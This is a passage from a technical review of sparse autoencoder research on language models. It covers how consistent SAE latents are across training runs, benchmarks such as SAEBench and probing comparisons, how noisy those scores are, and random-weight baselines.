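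Ghosh and colleagues prove that separate training runs converge to the same dictionary as the amount of data grows, if training finds the best solution and this solution is unique up to the order of the latents. Reducing the reconstruction error guarantees neither condition, so the dictionaries may differ even with more data.

### Why the most important latents can recur least

Delisle and Tan found that the latents with the largest effect on a language model's predictions were less likely than randomly chosen latents to recur in another training run, so the disagreement between runs is not limited to minor latents. They set each latent in an SAE to zero, measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose, and took the 50 latents with the largest effect. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in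 the other SAE. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of these 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The table shows the share of latents that recurred in another run. The last two columns give the results of two remedies.

| Model | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50 after training without PC1 | Top 50 after excluding latents aligned with PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
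| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The cause is PC1, the direction that holds most of the variance in models with massive activations. The two SAEs with latents at 5 and 5 illustrate this if (1, 0, 0) is PC1. A single latent along PC1 could reconstruct this part of the activation, but so could many pairs or larger groups of latents that point partly along PC1 and whose other components cancel. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Each SAE had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in regular use. At most 2.6% of the tiles in any model recurred in another run. Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, didn't have the problem.

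The example also shows why tiles appear so important. Setting the latent along (0.6, 0.8, 0) to zero leaves (3, −4, 0) in place of (6, 0, 0). The activation loses half its length along PC1 and gains a large component in a direction where it had none. Delisle and Tan tested which change does the damage by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. Much of the tiles' importance therefore comes from how the SAE divided up PC1, since removing one tile disrupts a cancellation that the SAE created.

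The result also depends on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive activations with other positive values of the same latent instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred without any remedy, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Setting latents to zero therefore partly explains the earlier GPT-2 figure, but the problem remains in Pythia-1.4B even when latents aren't set to zero.

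One remedy is to add a small penalty on the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so all exact reconstructions of PC1 within that limit score equally well. In the example, the two tiles' activations sum to 10, but a single latent along (1, 0, 0) would need an activation of only 6, so the penalty favours the single latent. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the penalty raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%.

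The penalty mainly made different runs divide up the PC1 direction in similar ways, rather than simply replacing the tiles with a single latent. The number of latents that point partly along PC1 rose from about 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now recurred, compared with 3% before. This agreement between runs doesn't show that the model divides up the direction in the same way.

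ReLU SAEs include such a penalty from the start, and between 95% and 100% of their top 50 latents recurred in every model tested. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Rare latents may explain part of the conflict. They were numerous in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs and lowered their average, whereas Delisle and Tan scored only latents that fire on at least about one token in a thousand.

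As a more direct remedy, Delisle and Tan train the SAE without PC1 and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. For an SAE that is already trained, leaving latents that overlap with PC1 out of the importance ranking gives similar results. But neither remedy makes the dictionary as a whole much more consistent between runs. After PC1 was removed, still only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred, so most of the disagreement between runs must have other causes.

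### Stable subspaces without stable latents

Two runs may also learn the same part of activation space but divide it along different axes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's direction. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. With more training data, the share of these unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

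Stable latents contributed more to both reconstruction and prediction. Because unstable latents fire less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, and this still degraded the model much less. This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan, but Gerasimov and colleagues sampled latents at random, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of the ranking. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive relationship between importance and reproducibility.

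The unstable latents' directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions, with an effective dimension 59–65% that of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. A subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one run also fitted those of other runs well.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this could happen. They placed 80 features in random directions in a 32-dimensional space, and 20 more in a single plane within it. The SAEs found the first 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time, although different runs found similar subspaces for them. The SAEs therefore could not reliably identify these 20 features individually, even though the data contained them.

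The evidence for stable subspaces in GPT-2 is weaker than it sounds, because two random subspaces that each fill 60% of the dimensions also overlap a great deal. Delisle and Tan measured the overlap between runs for a related group, GPT-2 latents with unusually high PC1 alignment. The score was 0.68, where 1 means identical subspaces, compared with 0.59 expected by chance. In Pythia-6.9B, where the group spans far fewer dimensions, the score was 0.27, compared with 0.03 by chance.

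Gerasimov and colleagues' second piece of evidence is harder to attribute to size. They trained a classifier to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on other runs. They acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises from a shared subspace. A stable subspace is evidence that the model's activations have some structure there, but it doesn't validate the individual latents inside it. An explanation of one unstable latent may describe an arbitrary axis.

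### When wrong latents recur

Agreement between runs can reveal some failures that other scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated interpretability scores could still be high. But agreement is only informative if nothing the runs share, apart from the model, could produce it.

Some reported agreement between SAEs may come from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed. Brzozowski and Chung make a similar criticism of archetypal SAEs, which tie decoder directions to points derived from the data. Citing their own concurrent work,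 they attribute these SAEs' reported stability to runs that started from the same clusters of data points.

Agreement between runs with different seeds doesn't show that latents are correct if the training objective favours the wrong ones. In the earlier example of feature hedging, the latent with the lowest possible error is a blend of the parent and child features. Every successful run will find this blend, so the runs will agree perfectly even though the model has no feature in that direction. *Sparse but Wrong* describes the same kind of blending when L0 is too low. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues more generally that the objective can reward merging and splitting features, so these errors don't depend on a particular encoder, a lack of data or a failure of training.

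This makes it hard to interpret methods that improve stability. Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training, which fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at 1, made SAEs from different seeds more alike. The constraint might lead SAEs to the model's features, but it could also increase agreement by narrowing which features they can learn, even if those features aren't the model's. In ordinary SAEs, this inner product correlated at 0.65 with how well a latent recurs in another SAE, but only at 0.32 with its automated interpretability score.

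Selecting latents that recur across training runs removes those that depend on one random start, but it keeps any blended or absorbed latent that every run learns. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many SAEs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents.

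## Benchmarks of practical use and how reliable they are

Separate training runs can produce the same wrong latent, so researchers also test whether latents are useful for tasks outside SAE training. If latents match the features a model represents, they should help people detect those features, tell related ones apart, and change one without disturbing the others. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs should have to show an improvement on a real task that is hard to fake.

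### The SAEBench tasks

The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues has eight measures. Three of them are loss recovered, automated interpretability and feature absorption. The other five put the latents to use:

- Sparse probing tests detection. For a concept such as "this text is French", one picks the k latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with k = 1 means that a single latent tracks the concept.
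- RAVEL tests editing. One copies the values of selected latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The cause score measures whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and the isolation score whether it still gives French as the language spoken there. The final score is the average of the two.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether zeroing a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a classifier.
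- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class.
- Unlearning tests whether forcing some latents to negative values removes knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves other knowledge intact.

In one SCR task, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier can therefore rely on gender instead of profession. They zero the latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on biographies with men and women in both jobs. The score is

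SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

where A_biased is the accuracy before zeroing, A_ablated the accuracy afterwards, and A_clean the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If these are 70%, 80% and 95%, the score is 10 / 25 = 0.4.

TPP compares accuracy losses:

TPP = average loss for the targeted class − average loss for the other classes

If zeroing the latents for "dentist" lowers the accuracy of the dentist classifier by 20 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by 5, the score for that class is 0.15.

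SCR and TPP use zeroing because it is a stricter test than steering. Steering a few latents strongly can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, but zeroing latents removes the concept completely only if they include every latent that carries it.

### Better reconstruction without better task scores

Karvonen and colleagues found that how well an SAE design balanced sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably predict its task scores. The Matryoshka SAE is the clearest example. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, it scored best on sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better. The original ReLU design had the worst loss recovered score, but with an L0 above 200 it scored best of all on single-latent probing.

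Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally raised loss recovered and automated interpretability scores for every design, but it worsened absorption. SCR fell for most designs, though it generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that SCR fell because larger dictionaries split concepts into narrower pieces. Zeroing a fixed number of latents also affects a smaller share of a larger dictionary, which could lower SCR, but they still saw declines when they varied the number zeroed.

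The SCR advantage of Matryoshka SAEs did not appear in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups poorly. The labelled tasks mostly concern broad concepts, such as language, profession or product type, which may suit Matryoshka SAEs because their smallest nested dictionary favours general features.

These results compare SAEs only with one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

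### Probing against ordinary classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained the ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text, using logistic regression and four other methods. They trained the SAE probes using logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

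Reporting whichever of many SAE probes did best on the test data would have favoured SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated having to choose a method in advance. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes can lower the test AUC, because a probe may do best on the validation data by luck.

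With up to 1,024 training examples, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when training data was scarce or unbalanced, since a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. They found no average gain, even with as few as two training examples or only 5% positive examples. SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

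On eight datasets where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The latent may still be faithful to Gemma if the model represents the English phrase separately, but it is a poor detector of the concept.

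An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, rather than only its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When those probes also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by members of the team, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the team searched for a strong baseline.

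The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Reconstruction clearly improved over that period, but newer designs did only slightly better at probing, and that trend was not statistically significant. The team concluded in its post that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

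In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on one safety task, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had harmful intent. They used 4,046 training examples and tested on 3,850 examples from other datasets. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as repeating it in capitals. The test set had different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

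A linear probe on the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.999 even on the unfamiliar examples. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. The reconstructions had therefore lost information, and a check on familiar data alone would have made the loss look negligible.

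The DeepMind team decided to do less basic research on SAEs, though it kept them as one of its tools. The probing results alone would not have changed its direction, but other groups had reported failures on probing, unlearning and steering, and the few clear successes seemed to come from narrow or contrived settings. The team recommended that future research focus less on the sparsity-reconstruction curve and more on understanding what limits SAEs in practice.

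### Steering and the choice of latents

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a chosen concept. SAEs did worse than simple methods such as asking for the concept in the prompt, or adding to the activations the difference between their averages on texts with and without the concept.

In their reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, and SAEs then came close to the benchmark's reference result from LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The dictionaries therefore contained directions that steer well, and the earlier scores partly reflected poor selection or labelling. But relying on supervision gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they find concepts without it. Good steering also doesn't show that the latents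 activate at the right times.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Comparisons with supervised probes may miss the best use of SAEs. An SAE can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs examples of the concept it should detect. Smith and colleagues found SAEs most promising for exploring unexplained behaviour. In their own study, for example, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded without detecting harm. The researchers fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probes too.

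Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find problems in datasets. A latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. The researchers used another latent to find that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing ended with a full stop more often than the human texts.

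However, logistic regression led to the same discovery in both cases. For the dataset of AI writing, the researchers ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation. An SAE could still have an advantage because it can separate patterns that a classifier blends into one direction. Using an SAE also saves work when someone has already trained it and described its latents.

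These discoveries concern datasets more than the model itself. The audits of a modified Claude Haiku 3.5 tested discovery about the model more directly, and SAEs did not reliably help. The audits covered only one model and one kind of hidden flaw, so they don't rule out discovery as a use for SAEs, but the evidence for it is still mostly individual examples.

### Usefulness and faithfulness

A faithful dictionary could fail these tasks. "Harmful intent" may be neither a feature of Gemma nor a simple combination of a few features, and the people who labelled the data may have applied their own standards. A linear probe can combine hundreds of small clues into one direction, while a probe on 20 faithful latents can use only those 20. Misleading patterns in the training data may also be real features of the model, in which case a perfect SAE would have latents for them and a probe could use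 them. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true features might give only a small advantage in probing.

An unfaithful dictionary could also do well on these benchmarks. The red-square latent from the first section would detect red squares perfectly, even if the model had only separate features for red and square. Similarly, the near-perfect linear probe for harmful intent is no evidence that Gemma has a single feature for it.

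A failed task is therefore stronger evidence against an SAE's usefulness than against its faithfulness. The drop of 0.048, however, bears directly on faithfulness, because it shows that the reconstruction lost something the model represents, whatever the right set of features is. Success on RAVEL also tells us more about faithfulness than success at probing does, because the edited latents have to change one of the model's answers and leave another unchanged.

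### How noisy the scores are

David Chanin, who worked on SAEBench, audited the reliability of six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). One of the six is a newer version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of the original five.

Chanin scored a single Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. Because the SAE never changed, any difference between the scores was noise. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Chanin multiplies this by 2.78, a factor that allows for having only five runs, to get the smallest difference between two SAEs that counts as reliable at the 95% level:

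smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 s

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

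For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average varied very little, so the two must have moved in opposite directions.

Noise probably doesn't explain the Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues reported a lead of 30–40% when they zeroed 20 latents. Chanin's SAE scored 0.263 in that setting. A 30% lead over that score would be about 0.08, while the smallest reliable difference is about 0.03.

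Small differences between designs are much harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training seeds each. The variants differed clearly by more than chance on only seven of 34 scores. Four of these were basic statistics such as mean squared error, and the other three were RAVEL's final score and two versions of probing on the 113 datasets. The best variant according to SCR with 10 latents was different for each training seed.

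### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. Scores for probing and automated interpretability rose, as did RAVEL's final score, but SCR and TPP often fell. TPP improved for all four SAEs when he zeroed 10 latents or fewer, and declined for all four when he zeroed 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. At the faster rate, an SAE would lose about 0.09 over the measured part of training, a large drop for a score that was 0.17 in the noise test.

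Chanin takes such declines as a clear sign that a metric is bad, because training should improve an SAE. But the training objective can reward feature absorption, and more absorption could make concepts harder to separate. A falling score might therefore mean that the SAE really got worse. Tests on data with known features are better evidence against the two metrics.

### Scores compared with known quality

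Chanin ran those tests on the artificial data from SynthSAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 values each) and built artificial versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so he could not check them this way.

He compared the rankings with Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. It is 1 if a task score ranks the SAEs in the same order as their true quality, and −1 if it ranks them in the opposite order. True quality means either the MCC, which measures how well decoder directions match the features, or F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times.

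| Task score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing for one feature, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing was the most reliable of the three, but it can stop distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

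SCR with 10 latents failed a simpler check, although it looks acceptable in the table. Chanin built a perfect SAE whose latents had exactly the right directions and activations for the 4,096 most frequent features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin doesn't explain why, but the cause may be that SCR zeroes a fixed number of latents. A perfect SAE represents an unwanted feature with one latent, so zeroing 10 also removes nine others that the classifier may need, whereas in a worse SAE more of the 10 could carry part of the unwanted feature. This would also help explain why the correlation turns negative when 500 latents are zeroed.

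SCR's correlation with MCC also changed with the artificial data, from +0.90 when feature strengths varied more to −0.10 when features were active more often. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, so both are imprecise. Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP. Without them, the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs lead comes from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and from their good feature recovery on SynthSAEBench.

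Some measures also don't test the SAE's decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, the scores for probing on the 113 datasets and for automated interpretability stayed at 0.881 and 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the SCR score fell to about zero. A high probing or interpretability score therefore can't show by itself that a latent's decoder direction is right. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 still scored 0.745 on the 113 datasets. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with random baselines more fully.

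### Why the most precise measure can be wrong

Mean squared error separated SAEs more cleanly than any task score did. For each measure, Chanin divided the spread in scores between the four long-trained SAEs by how much each SAE's score varied randomly between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for probing on the 113 datasets, 1.8 for automated interpretability, and 1.0 or less for RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores.

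Mean squared error has an advantage here because it is a plain average over many tokens, with no trained classifier or judge model to add noise. But the ratio only shows that a measure gives consistent results. An SAE's L0 would also score well on it, even though L0 doesn't measure whether any latent is correct. The share of latents that ever fire was the score that most clearly separated the four Matryoshka variants.

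Two precise measures can also consistently give different rankings. One Matryoshka variant had the best mean squared error for all three training seeds, while another had the best results all three times in probing with five latents on the 113 datasets. More seeds would make each ranking more certain without showing which variant has the better features. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the SynthSAEBench data best but recovered its features poorly, and a more precise measure of reconstruction would still have ranked them first.

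## Comparison with random baselines

On the 113 probing datasets, an SAE with random weights scored 0.745 and a trained one 0.881. Someone who saw only the 0.881 couldn't tell how much of it came from training. A score is evidence of faithful features only if SAEs without such features would usually score clearly lower. In terms of probability,

odds after the score = odds before × P(score | faithful) / P(score | unfaithful)

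A random baseline is a way to estimate how often unfaithful SAEs would reach a given score. Researchers put random parts into the SAE or the language model and score the result in the usual way. Suppose an SAE is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful before it is scored, and 90% of faithful SAEs would reach its score. If 80% of unfaithful SAEs would reach it too, the score raises the probability that the SAE is faithful from 50% to only 53%. If only 5% of unfaithful SAEs would reach it, the probability rises to 95%.

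### Three partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed SAEs explaining most of the variance while missing most features, also tested SAEs on real activations. They built three baselines, each with one part at or near random values while the rest trains normally:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. The encoder learns when to activate each latent and how strongly.
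- The frozen encoder has random encoder vectors that never change. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely determines which text activates a latent.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If a training step takes a direction too far, the method moves it back to the limit.

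They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the model has dimensions, or 73,728 for Gemma. This table shows BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
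|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The introduction adds explained variance (0.79 against 0.85). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the other three come from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline does this well on all four measures.

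"Match" is also too strong for some of these results. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure across all layers, models and baselines. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. One baseline on Llama apparently failed to train, with an explained variance of zero, which makes the count look slightly worse for the baselines. But with only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

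### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have learned the model's features. They calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that the baseline must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

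The calculation rules out exact matches, but the adjustments need not be small. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

which has a cosine of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with f.

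Several latents can also share a feature. If four latents with unrelated starting directions each move towards f in this way and fire together, their sum has a length of 2.4 along f and about 1.6 at right angles to it, so the cosine between the sum and f is 0.83. With 160 latents active per token, an SAE can use several latents for some features.

A stricter test confirms that small turns matter. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, a latent could turn by at most 18 degrees, which was enough to reach a cosine of 0.31 with a direction perpendicular to its start. The SAE still explained 69% of the variance, compared with 43% when equivalent random directions were fixed. A soft-frozen decoder is therefore partly trained, and its success doesn't show that random directions are enough.

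The soft-frozen SAE is still a problem for the causal editing score. It edited the model as well as the trained SAE did, even though a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature would fail the usual matching thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8. RAVEL learns which latents to copy, so it can combine many imprecise ones into an accurate edit. A high score shows that the dictionary contains useful combinations of directions, but not that any single latent has the right direction.

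The idea for this baseline came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. This is consistent with the finding that reconstruction settles long before different runs converge on the same directions, but it doesn't show that the directions stay near their starting points for the rest of training.

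### What the fully frozen baselines show

The frozen decoder is a stricter test of reconstruction, and a rough calculation shows what its score means. Take any activation x of length 1 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and pick the 160 of 73,728 random directions dᵢ that have the highest cosines cᵢ with it. Each cosine is small, at about 0.07, but their squares add up to S ≈ 0.69. Consider the reconstruction

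x̂ = λ Σ cᵢdᵢ

for some scale λ. Its part along x has length λS. The remaining parts point in unrelated directions, so together they have a squared length of about λ²S. The squared error is then

(1 − λS)² + λ²S

which is smallest at λ = 1 / (1 + S), where the reconstruction accounts for S / (1 + S), or 41%, of the squared length. Korznikov and colleagues measured 43% at layer 12 and 40% at layer 19 for BatchTopK SAEs whose frozen directions were evenly spread. The same calculation gives 30% for Llama-3-8B, where they measured 27%. An SAE can thus explain about 40% of the variance in Gemma because it has many random directions to choose from, without any knowledge of the model's features. (The 57% in the table comes from random directions that follow the overall spread of real activations, so that baseline does contain some information about the model.)

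The trained SAEs' 85% is far above this level, so explained variance separates trained dictionaries from random ones very clearly.

The frozen encoder is the stricter test for explanation scores and probing, because both depend only on when latents fire, and the two decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn this. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had explanation scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The trained SAE averaged 0.90, so the explanation score does distinguish a random encoder from a trained one. Single-latent probing distinguishes them less clearly, with the random encoder scoring 0.64 and the trained SAE 0.72. The random encoder keeps 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which again gives 0.5. Probing picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in such a large set will track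 a concept by chance.

On RAVEL, even an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, the average of about 0 for cause and about 1 for isolation. At layer 12, the fully frozen decoder scores only slightly higher. At layer 19 and in Llama, the baselines score 0.48 to 0.52 and the trained SAEs only 0.51 to 0.53, so their close agreement mostly shows that none of the edits worked well.

Published work has so far built on these results more than it has challenged them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites them without objection and describes its own audit as complementary. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and considering the gap on each measure separately, instead of giving a single pass or fail.

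### SAEs on models with random weights

Another kind of baseline leaves the SAE alone and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
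- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) left in place;
- a control with trained weights in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that the model can't tell which token it is reading.

A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents per SAE and then, in the fuzzing test, judged whether marked tokens fit those explanations. Scores for the trained and random models were similar, especially in the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance and reconstruction cosine similarity also did not distinguish trained from random models in many settings. Loss recovered is not a useful test here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

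The explanation score was also insensitive to the SAE's quality. On Pythia-1B, very small SAEs with only four active latents explained clearly less variance than the standard ones but had similar explanation scores.

One measure did show a difference. Heap and colleagues took the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly and calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

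H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. This entropy is 0 if the latent fires on a single token, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if it fires equally on four. In trained models it rose from layer to layer. In random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent fired on "trainers", whether these were shoes, fitness instructors or medical devices. In a randomised model, another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and "Stark Raving Solutions".

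Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high explanation scores. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, since the control had the highest entropy and its latents were nearly impossible to explain.

### How text structure passes through random weights

A latent for "trainers" in an untrained model is less mysterious than it sounds. The model gives each token its own vector, and the residual stream carries that vector upwards. More generally, suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

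Wx = (WD)z

which is a sparse sum with the same z and new directions WD. An SAE can therefore find the same pattern of activity after the random layer as before it.

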